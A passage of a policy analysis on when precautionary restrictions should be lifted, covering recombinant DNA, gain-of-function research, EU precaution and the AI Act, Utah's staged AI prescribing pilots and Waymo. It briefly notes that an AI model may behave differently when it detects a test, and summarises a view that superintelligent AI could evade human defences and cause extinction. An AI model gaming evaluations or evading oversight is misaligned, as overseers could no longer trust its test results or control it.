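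In May 1977, opponents went to court to block a risk-assessment study that Rowe and Martin had planned. The court refused an injunction in March 1978. If the opponents had won, NIH would have lost one of its few ways to find out whether its restrictions were necessary.

| Date | Change | Basis | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1975 | Pause ends for most experiments | Plans for containment | Conference vote, then NIH's committee |
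| June 1976 | Detailed containment rules | Expert judgement and a public hearing | NIH director |
| January 1979 | Lower containment for most classes, and exemptions for the safest | Falmouth, and further meetings on viruses and plant pathogens | NIH director, with clearance from the health department |
| 1979 to August 1982 | More exemptions, lower containment and fewer prior approvals, in small steps | Risk-assessment experiments and experience | NIH director, and from June 1981 the head of its infectious disease institute |

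NIH spent two years on the revision that took effect in January 1979. It mailed a 136-page proposal to more than 2,500 people and held another public hearing. The new guidelines finally included a procedure for changing them. Anyone could propose an amendment, which NIH published at least 30 days before an open committee meeting. The committee voted on a recommendation, and a named official made the decision and published it. After the revision, NIH amended the rules about every three months.

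The criterion for lifting the restrictions was largely developed along the way. The scientists at Asilomar had agreed in advance that ratings should go up or down with experience, but the procedure for changing them came almost four years later. The standard of proof was never quantified. A 1994 Federal Register notice approves four later changes because they present "no significant risk to health or the environment", which leaves a lot to the committee's judgement.

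Fredrickson's revision even allowed for abolishing the guidelines once they were no longer needed, but nobody has abolished them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards but require less oversight of low-risk research.

### Scientists judging their own case

Berg chose the Asilomar participants, and nearly all of them did recombinant DNA research or closely related work. Science for the People, an activist group that included the geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, sent the meeting an open letter. The group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, and it wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. Susan Wright's critical history, *Molecular Politics*, covers the Falmouth workshop in a chapter on "the politics of risk assessment".

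The Asilomar statement also covers only accidents. It omits deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering human genes, although *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that Berg had encouraged discussion of the ethics at a meeting in 1973. States were dealing with weapons separately through the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

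The complaint about self-interest is reasonable, but the Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that by 1978 the scientists' original guidelines had turned out to be unnecessarily restrictive. Cambridge, Massachusetts, also provided something close to an independent check. In 1976 its city council imposed a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT, and appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA at the start. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. NIH later added outsiders to its own committee, which began with 14 scientists and grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to have expertise in areas such as law, ethics or public health.

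Defenders of the relaxations mostly rely on the safety record since then. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. In 2008 Berg said that nobody had reported an incident in 33 years. This is stronger evidence than an accident-free record under tight limits would be, because most of the experiments took place after NIH had loosened the rules. If a million independent experiments cause no accident, the chance of an accident in each is probably below about 3 in a million. This estimate assumes that someone would have noticed an accident, and it doesn't cover misuse or the experiments that remained prohibited. Fredrickson adds, fairly, that later safety can't show whether the caution of 1975 was sensible given what people knew then.

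### Gain-of-function research

The US government took a different approach to ending its pause on gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. In October 2014 it stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. It resumed funding in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure that set out who would judge the risk of each proposal. The government did this without having shown that the risk was low.

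The policy has tightened sharply since. In May 2025 an executive order suspended federally funded work that might count as "dangerous" gain-of-function research. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* replaced the earlier review policies with a ban on funding anything that meets the definition. Borderline projects can get funding if an independent body finds that they fall outside the definition. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review, so the condition for lifting it is again procedural.

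The ban has no exit criterion, only a review of the whole policy at least every four years. Researchers who find that their work may have become dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, but there is no comparable procedure for showing that a banned type of experiment has become safe enough to allow. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban is broad enough to hamper the response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, wanted investment in safer facilities and training instead, which is closer to the approach at Asilomar.

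### Why the DNA pause was easier to end

Researchers could test recombinant DNA safely and learn something general from the result. The experiments most likely to answer their questions were the ones they had deferred, so safe testing at first looked impossible. Containment solved much of that problem by letting them study a weakened organism in a sealed laboratory. Most of the field used the same strain, E. coli K-12, so a finding about it applied to thousands of experiments.

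Few people had to agree, and NIH had power over most of them because it funded their work. Congress considered 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either house, so no national law ever required private companies to follow the NIH guidelines. Most companies followed them voluntarily. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that the scientific advisers to the governments behind the European Molecular Biology Organization left each country to choose between the American and British guidelines.

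Writers on AI often cite Asilomar as a success. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses it to argue that careful controls need not sacrifice scientific progress, and says tiered containment enabled decades of research without a documented public health incident. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) also calls the Asilomar measures effective, and cites a 2015 study by Grace that found parallels with AI, including the novelty of the risks and the difficulty of reasoning about them. But the experts at Falmouth concluded that K-12 had been harmless all along. The DNA record is therefore good evidence that NIH could loosen its rules safely, but much weaker evidence that the rules had prevented a disaster.

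Of everything in the recombinant DNA case, AI policy most lacks the procedure NIH added in 1978. *The Law of Stop* (2026), on legal powers to halt AI systems, finds that current provisions include almost nothing on reopening in steps as evidence comes in. Copying NIH's procedure would still leave two difficulties. First, an AI model, unlike a weakened bacterium, may behave differently when it detects a test, and results for one model may not hold for the next. Second, AI has no equivalent of NIH. The 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments was addressed to rival companies with no common funder, and they kept building.

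## European law: precautionary measures that must be reviewed

NIH restricted recombinant DNA research two and a half years before it wrote a procedure for changing its rules, whereas European law requires review from the start. Since 2000 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has held that a precautionary measure should last only while the science is unsettled and the risk seems too high. This evidence criterion is sensible in principle, but the EU kept one such measure for decades without settling the science. In 2026 it also postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI for reasons unrelated to whether the AI was safe.

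### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle has more than 20 definitions. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, picks out three, which differ mainly in who has to prove what.

The weak form of the precautionary principle comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The declaration does not assign the burden of proof. The strong form comes from a statement that 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998. It covers any threat to health or the environment, leaves out costs, and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. The super-strong form comes from the president of Friends of the Earth, who told a US Senate committee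 in 2002 that risky activities should stop "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

Only the super-strong form of the precautionary principle has an explicit criterion for ending a measure, and nobody can meet it. Kaivanto points out that, read literally, it demands 100% certainty, more than a criminal court needs to convict. The weak form at least implies a cost criterion, since a measure that removes too little risk for its cost is not cost-effective.

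The best-known objection to strong precaution, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that it forbids every option, including doing nothing. A government that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, which also kills people. A regulator that holds back a new drug protects patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. Strong precaution seems to give an answer only because people overlook one of the two risks.

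Sunstein later defended a narrower principle in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) and *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), arguing that regulators can reasonably concentrate on eliminating the worst outcome when it is catastrophic and nobody can give it a reliable probability. They still have to consider what the precaution costs and whether it creates grave risks of its own. That last check matters a great deal for AI, because someone who thinks a halt would give a reckless rival the lead sees a possible catastrophe on both sides and can't use the narrower principle to decide which to avoid.

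### The Commission's conditions

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is much closer to the weak form. It was meant to help officials balance the freedom of individuals and companies against the need to reduce risks to health and the environment. Under it, measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory, and consistent with similar existing measures. Officials should examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, and review the measures as new data arrive.

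In the press release that accompanied the document, the European Commission added that measures should stay in force as long as the data are incomplete, imprecise or inconclusive and the risk is "considered too high to be imposed on society". A precautionary measure can therefore end in two ways, neither of which has a deadline. Scientists can settle the question, in which case the measure is either dropped or becomes an ordinary restriction on a known danger, or society can decide to accept the risk. Whether to accept the risk is a political question rather than a scientific one: CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted*, a notice from the EU's research information service, quotes the Commission's view that judging an acceptable level of risk is "an entirely political responsibility".

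The burden of proof can also shift. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Under the precautionary principle, officials may instead require the producer to prove there is no danger, but only case by case. Who has the burden can matter more than the wording of the exit criterion, because that party usually pays for the research and loses if the results are unclear.

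World trade law adds a duty to seek the missing evidence. Under Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary measures, a government that lacks sufficient scientific evidence may restrict a product provisionally, but it must then seek the information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time". In a 1999 case about Japanese testing requirements for imported fruit, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the reasonable period depends on the circumstances, including how hard the information is to get. Japan lost partly because the missing information would have been fairly easy to get.

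### Thirty years of hormone-treated beef

American farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The European Community banned meat from such cattle and applied the ban to American imports from January 1989. The ban covered six hormones, three natural and three synthetic. In 1995 the UN's food standards body, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, approved the use of five of them, by 33 votes to 29 with 7 abstentions.

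The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO and won in January 1998, because the Community had no risk assessment that dealt with residues of these hormones in meat. The Community had not relied on Article 5.7, since it did not regard the ban as provisional. It kept the ban and commissioned 17 studies. In July 1999 the United States put punitive duties on $116.8 million worth of European goods a year.

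In 2003 the EU changed the legal basis for its hormone bans. It made the ban on one hormone, oestradiol, permanent because its scientific advisers considered the substance a carcinogen. It called the ban on the other five provisional while it looked for more complete information. The EU's food safety agency reviewed newer studies in 2007 and saw no grounds for revising the earlier assessments. In 2008 a WTO panel found that the evidence on the five hormones was good enough for a normal risk assessment, so a provisional ban was not allowed. The panel had required a "critical mass" of new evidence to reopen a question that earlier assessments had settled. The Appellate Body thought this test too strict and reversed the finding, but did not decide whether the provisional ban was allowed.

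The two sides then settled. In 2009 the EU agreed to let in a quota of hormone-free beef duty-free, and in 2019 it reserved most of that quota for American farmers. Neither deal lifted the ban. By 2019 the ban was 30 years old, and its "provisional" part had been in place for 16 years.

The EU carried out reviews and paid for research, so officials didn't ignore their duty. The problem was the criterion for lifting the ban. If a measure stays until the evidence is conclusive, every inconclusive review extends it, and small risks from residues in food rarely produce conclusive evidence. An expiry date would at least have required a new vote to keep the ban.

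### Permit, wait or restrict

Kaivanto offers a rule for deciding when more evidence is worth waiting for. He divides the expected cost of a false alarm by the expected cost of a miss. In the notation of the two-error rule, the ratio is

R = (1 − p)C / pH.

Now suppose scientists run a study that gives the technology a danger score. Harmless technologies score 0 on average and dangerous ones score d, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. So d measures how well the science can tell the two apart. A score of x is exp(dx − d²/2) times as likely from a dangerous technology as from a harmless one. Restriction has the lower expected cost when that number exceeds R, which happens when x is above the cut-off

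x* = ln(R)/d + d/2.

If d = 1 and the expected loss from a miss is 50 times that from a false alarm, then R = 0.02 and the cut-off is −3.4. Even a harmless technology would score below that in only about one in 3,000 studies, so the study is nearly certain to end in a restriction and there is no point in waiting for it. If R = 0.2, the cut-off is −1.1 and a harmless technology has about a 13% chance of scoring below it, so the study might change the decision.

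That gives three zones. The regulator should restrict at once when R is very small and permit at once when it is very large. In between, Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring. The zones below assume that the regulator ignores any chance below about 0.4% that a study will change its mind, which is roughly the tolerance in Kaivanto's illustrations.

| How well science separates danger from safety (d) | Restrict if R is below | Wait and monitor | Permit if R is above |
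|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no better than a coin toss) | 1 | Never | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.23 to 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.043 to 23 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 to 1,500 | 1,500 |

Better science widens the middle zone, which can help experts who disagree about p agree on what to do next. Recall the experts whose estimates of p ran from 0.0001 to 0.1, with H at 1,000 times C. The ratio is about 10 for the most optimistic expert and 0.009 for the most pessimistic. If tests are useless, the optimist should permit and the pessimist should restrict. At d = 1, the optimist should wait for the study, but the pessimist should still restrict. At d = 2, both should wait. They would still disagree if the score fell between −1.4 and 2.2, because the optimist restricts only above 2.2 and the pessimist restricts unless the score is below −1.4.

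Kaivanto applies the top row of the table to politics. If people stop trusting scientists, d is zero for them, and even a slight difference in how they see the costs sends them to opposite extremes. Anyone who treats a harm as infinitely bad also ends up at an extreme. Their ratio is zero whatever the evidence, so no study could persuade them to lift the restriction.

The rule's weakness is that it requires numbers for p, C and H, and Kaivanto concedes that interest groups will fight over all three. It is more useful for identifying what a dispute is about than for settling it.

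### Why sandboxes suit products better than models

A regulatory sandbox is a trial of a new product under a regulator's supervision, usually for about six months and on a limited scale. These limits cap the harm from a mistake, which keeps the cost ratio in the wait-and-monitor zone while the regulator and the company learn more. Britain's medicines regulator started one for AI medical devices in 2024.

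Kaivanto thinks general-purpose AI models fit this scheme badly. To calculate the ratio, a regulator has to know what people will do with the product. Unlike a tool that only reads X-rays, a general-purpose model has an open-ended set of uses, and its users include careless people and criminals. People can run some models on their own computers, and copies cross borders easily. The regulator therefore can't list the possible costs, let alone estimate them.

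This is a good reason to doubt that success in a sandbox shows a model is safe everywhere, but a weaker reason not to run the trial. That is because a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can still limit who uses it and for how long, and the regulator may learn about dangers it had not thought to list.

*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a broader version of the argument. It holds that precaution-based risk management was developed for older "big data" AI and does not suit language models, and it prefers rules for specific applications. The EU has since moved some way in that direction. Its 2026 amendment lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, run an EU-wide sandbox for certain systems. These include products that a developer builds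 on its own general-purpose model, and such products at least have a describable purpose, even when the underlying model doesn't.

### The exits in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties such as risk management, testing and documentation on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and policing. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act provides several ways for a system or model to leave these categories.

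| Exit | Who starts it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a use from the high-risk list (Article 7) | Commission | The use no longer poses any significant risk, and overall protection does not fall |
| Exempt one system on the list (Article 6) | Its provider | The system poses no significant risk, for example because it does a narrow procedural task |
| Reassess a model designated as a systemic risk (Article 52) | Its provider, at least six months after the designation | Objective, detailed and new reasons |
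| Change the compute threshold (Article 51) | Commission | The threshold no longer reflects the state of the art |
| Periodic review (Article 112) | Commission, on set dates | Nothing specific |

Removing a use from the list is harder than adding one. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains both tests. The Commission must find that a use is at least as risky as those already listed before adding it, but must find that no significant risk remains before removing it. A use could therefore have to stay on the list even though its risk is too low for it to be added today. The criteria for judging risk include the system's benefits to individuals and society, but not what the duties cost the provider. The British nuclear operator in an earlier section can refuse a measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate,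 but an AI provider can't get a use removed from the list on that ground.

The condition on overall protection is even stricter if officials take it literally, because nearly every duty protects someone a little, so removing one would nearly always reduce protection.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, either the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block a removal by the Commission within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission's power to make such changes runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The veto is a decent safeguard against loosening restrictions quietly, but it also means that three institutions have to go along with any removal.

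The exemption for a single system is far easier to use, because the provider makes the first judgement. The provider documents its reasons and registers the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. A system that profiles people can never be exempted. The Commission may add grounds for exemption if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that the list covers harmless systems, and it must delete a ground if there is such evidence that people need the protection.

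The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Its provider can argue that the model is exceptional and poses no such risk. If the Commission designates a model by its own decision, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after a refusal. The Commission must consider the request but doesn't have to grant it.

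The threshold can be raised or lowered. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, which is an argument for lowering it. But the Act defines the relevant capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so as those models improve, there is also an argument for raising it. A model could in principle leave the category because newer models had overtaken it, even though it could cause as much harm as before. That is a poor reason to release a model from a safety rule, unless society's defences have improved in the meantime.

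There has been little opportunity to use these exits. Removing a use from the high-risk list could not have relieved anyone by late 2026, because the high-risk duties had not begun. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, so no provider could have requested a reassessment before February 2026. The 2026 amendment did not change the compute threshold. The Commission must review the high-risk list and the list of banned practices every year, but its first full evaluation of the Act isn't due until August 2029.

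### The postponement of 2026

The EU loosened the Act in 2026 by passing a new law. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of a "digital omnibus", a package to simplify the EU's technology rules. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start.

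| High-risk systems | Old start date | New start date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Annex III list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

One official reason for the postponement was that the harmonised technical standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply, were late. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* reports that the bodies missed that deadline and then a second one, in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, after the postponement, and the rest were still in development. Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. According to the preamble to the new law, keeping the old date risked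 raising companies' costs by more than the benefits would justify.

The changes did not rely on any of the Act's exit criteria. Nobody had to show that hiring software or credit scoring had become less risky, and the preamble doesn't say that they had. It says the changes maintain the level of protection, which is hard to accept for the 16 months in which people will go without that protection.

The Commission originally proposed that the duties begin six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or 12 months after for AI in products, and no later than the dates in the table. Parliament and the Council dropped this criterion and kept the dates. Outsiders can check a fixed date more easily than a finding of readiness by the institution responsible for much of the preparation. But if most of the standards are still missing in late 2027, the case for this postponement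 will equally support another.

The delay will be permanent for some systems. The Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties start, until their makers significantly change the design. The amendment clarifies that having one unit on the market by then exempts the whole type and model. A company that lawfully sells a single copy of its hiring software by 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same design indefinitely without meeting the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

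The same law loosened other parts of the Act and tightened a few. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or efficiency usually no longer counts. It exempted machinery from the Act's direct duties and required the Commission to write equivalent ones into machinery law by August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

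In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the postponement, arguing that the Act overregulates and imposes excessive requirements on high-risk systems. She considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has mainly bought itself time. Other critics object to the postponement because they want the protection sooner. Both criticisms can be right, since a delay gives up protection for a while without reducing any excessive duty.

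### Letting resilience take more of the load

A society can also reduce a risk by getting better at coping with the harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it "must become central". They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on making models safe or keeping them from people who would misuse them. They criticise people who treat slowing AI's progress as the main way to keep society safe, but they accept that slowing it can provide valuable time.

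The position builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the view of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

Resilience can justify looser restrictions because it lowers H, the harm from a miss. Suppose H starts at 1,000C, and faster vaccine production and better-protected computer networks cut it by 90%. The cut-off for restricting rises from about 0.1% to about 1%, so a restriction on a model with a 0.5% chance of being dangerous is no longer justified. Resilience could even supply an exit criterion that doesn't depend on understanding the model. For example, the filter could be loosened once the vaccine factories are running, which outsiders can check more easily than a claim about what a model would never do. Kapoor and colleagues plan to research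 ways to improve resilience, but they don't say how much resilience would be enough to end any particular restriction.

The argument fails for a disaster that leaves nobody to recover. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute expects that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would pursue the wrong goals and cause human extinction, and it thinks only a sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent this. On that view, building even a large number of vaccine factories hardly lowers H, because an AI that surpasses humans in every field, including military ones, could get around human-designed defences.

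The two camps disagree mostly about which disasters are survivable. An AI-assisted epidemic probably is survivable, at least with preparation, so resilience could reasonably replace some of the limits on models' answers about biology. But people might not survive a hostile superintelligence, and better preparation for epidemics is no reason to relax limits on building one.

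## AI prescribing and driverless cars: oversight that loosens in stages

Utah's regulatory sandbox lets the state set aside one of its rules for a company for a limited time. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced that it had state authorisation for a pilot, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Nolla's AI diagnoses acne in adults and prescribes skin treatments from a short list. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages in which a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. This evidence criterion is based on a count of cases, whereas NIH loosened its DNA rules one class of experiment at a time.

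The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter process, in which two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. A company can apply to leave that stage only after its AI has agreed with the physicians at least 95% of the time across "hundreds of cases" and missed no hard stops. A hard stop is a rule that requires the AI to turn a patient away or refer them to a physician, for example if the patient is pregnant. In the last stage, physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

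An earlier Utah pilot, with a company called Doctronic, uses AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written.

| Stage | Nolla: new acne prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals, as first agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physicians approve every case beforehand | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| 2. Physicians review every case afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
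| 3. Physicians review a sample | Weekly, or at least 10% a month in the state's version | 5–10% a month |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists what the company must measure at each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing score for any of these measures. The 95% rule is better because it is clear when a company has failed to meet it.

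Doctronic's case count was also too low for the roughly 200 medicines on its list, since 250 patients averaged little more than one per medicine. The office has since changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines, and it still has to approve the move to the second stage.

### What halts or reverses the loosening

A company that misses a benchmark stays at its current stage. If there is a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure, the company must report it within 24 hours, the AI stops prescribing on its own, and physicians go back to approving every prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can also end a pilot at any time and for any reason. Its published rules include no test for loosening oversight again after a reversal.

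Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months from launch and binds the company to its safety protocol. The parties can amend the protocol if they all sign. That makes it a fairly weak precommitment, since the regulator and the company could agree to weaken the safety requirements.

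In April 2026, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately and complained about how late it had learned of the agreement. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that a physician still reviewed every renewal, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. That answer is reasonable for the first stage, but the state won't be able to give it in the second. The board is only advisory, and fostering innovation is one of the three official objectives of the office that runs the pilots.

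After about three months, Doctronic was still in the first stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had left most of those measures for later stages, so it may have to decide whether to loosen oversight before it knows what patients gain from the AI.

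Outsiders can check more here than in most of the cases so far. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* expects each company to publish the date of every move to a new stage and the benchmark results that triggered it. Companies are also expected to compare how often the AI disagrees with physicians with how often physicians disagree with each other. Without that comparison, a 95% agreement rule is hard to interpret, because if two competent physicians disagree in 8% of cases, an AI as good as either of them would probably fail. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that Doctronic's reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, but it gives no figures.

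Utah may soon treat the stages differently in law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft bill that defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Reviewing a prescription afterwards would not count, so moving to the second stage would put an AI in a different legal class.

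### What a clean record shows

Suppose that an AI's true failure rate is f and that cases are independent. The chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% after 100 cases without a failure, 1.2% after 250 and 0.6% after 500. The true rate may be far lower, but no one can tell from the record alone.

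Whether such a bound is good enough depends on how much harm a failure could cause. With a 0.6% bound, up to one patient in 167 could get the wrong acne cream, which seems tolerable. But Doctronic's list includes apixaban, a blood thinner for people at risk of stroke, and a 1.2% bound would allow up to one bad renewal in 83.

The bound is also easy to misuse, because only cases that could have revealed the failure count towards n. If 10 of the first 100 patients should have triggered a hard stop and the AI caught all 10, the upper bound on its rate of missed hard stops is 26%, not the 3% that comes from counting all 100 patients. The bound also assumes that the AI stays the same. Doctronic's proposal includes feedback loops that put clinical outcomes into the AI's training, and after a substantial update the earlier cases are evidence about a different system.

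An AI can meet the 95% agreement rule even if its true rate of disagreement with physicians is above 5%. If physicians disagree with the AI in 5 of 100 cases, the true rate could be as high as 10%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 5%, a company could have at most one disagreement in 100 cases.

Checking a fixed share of cases works poorly in a small pilot. Suppose the AI develops a fault that affects 1% of prescriptions. If it writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check 10% of them, there is a 63% chance that the month's sample includes a faulty one. If it writes 100 a month, the chance is below 10%. Requiring a minimum number of checks would fix this with little extra work.

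### Why repeated checks mislead

A 5% error rate applies to a test run once, at a time chosen in advance. If an AI's true failure rate is 3%, the chance that its first 100 cases are all clean is just under 5%. But if the company can restart the count after every failure and loosen oversight as soon as it gets 100 clean cases in a row, the same AI has about a 79% chance of passing within 1,000 cases, because it gets more attempts to pass by luck.

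The same thing happens in drug trials. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe showed in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969) that a researcher who tests a useless treatment at the 5% level five times as the data come in, and stops at the first positive result, has about a 14% chance of wrongly concluding that it works. With ten tests, the chance is about 19%.

Abraham Wald solved this problem during the Second World War for factories that tested batches of goods. His sequential test allows a check after every case. The tester picks an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, then keeps a running ratio of how likely the data are under the acceptable rate to how likely they are under the unacceptable rate. Suppose the rates are 0.5% and 3%, and the tester wants at most about a 5% chance of mistaking either rate for the other. A case without a failure multiplies the ratio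 by 0.995/0.97, or about 1.026. A failure multiplies it by 0.005/0.03, or one sixth. The tester loosens oversight when the ratio reaches 19 and abandons the trial when it falls to 1/19.

An AI with no failures passes this test after 116 cases. One failure adds about 70 cases, and two failures within the first 27 cases end the trial. The company can look at the data as often as it likes because Wald's boundaries account for repeated looks.

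Clinical trials usually analyze their interim data at a few planned points. Stuart Pocock's 1977 method uses the same threshold at every analysis. With five analyses, the trial stops only if chance would produce the result less than 1.6% of the time, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed thresholds that start extremely strict and end close to the ordinary 5%, so an early result must be overwhelming to stop the trial. A committee independent of the sponsor often reviews the interim data and applies the threshold.

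Utah's office and each company meet every month to discuss the cumulative data, but the office's published rules include no statistical correction for checking the data repeatedly. Adding one would be easy, and it would only need to apply to decisions to loosen oversight. Returning to full review by mistake takes up some physicians' time, so the state can reasonably return to it on weaker evidence.

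### Waymo's permits and record

California also loosens oversight of driverless cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one and for deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission then decides whether a company can carry passengers and charge them. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, got its driverless testing permit in 2018 and permission to charge for driverless rides in August 2023. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

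These stages depended much less on statistics than Utah's do. To get a deployment permit under the rules that applied to Waymo, a company had to certify that it had tested its cars and was satisfied that they were safe. The state did not require it to show that its cars crashed at a lower rate than human drivers.

Such a requirement would have taken a long time to meet. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they were safe. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have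 to drive about 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. But its record isn't free of deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. Waymo didn't cause that crash. If the death counts anyway, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and a second death would raise it further.

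Injuries are much more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to test whether driverless cars cause fewer of them. At the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's paper, 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over those 270 million miles. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large over so many miles. Waymo did the analysis itself, so the main doubt is whether it chose a fair comparison. The record also mostly covers city streets, since the public freeway service was less than eight months old when the analysis ended.

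### The freeway ban

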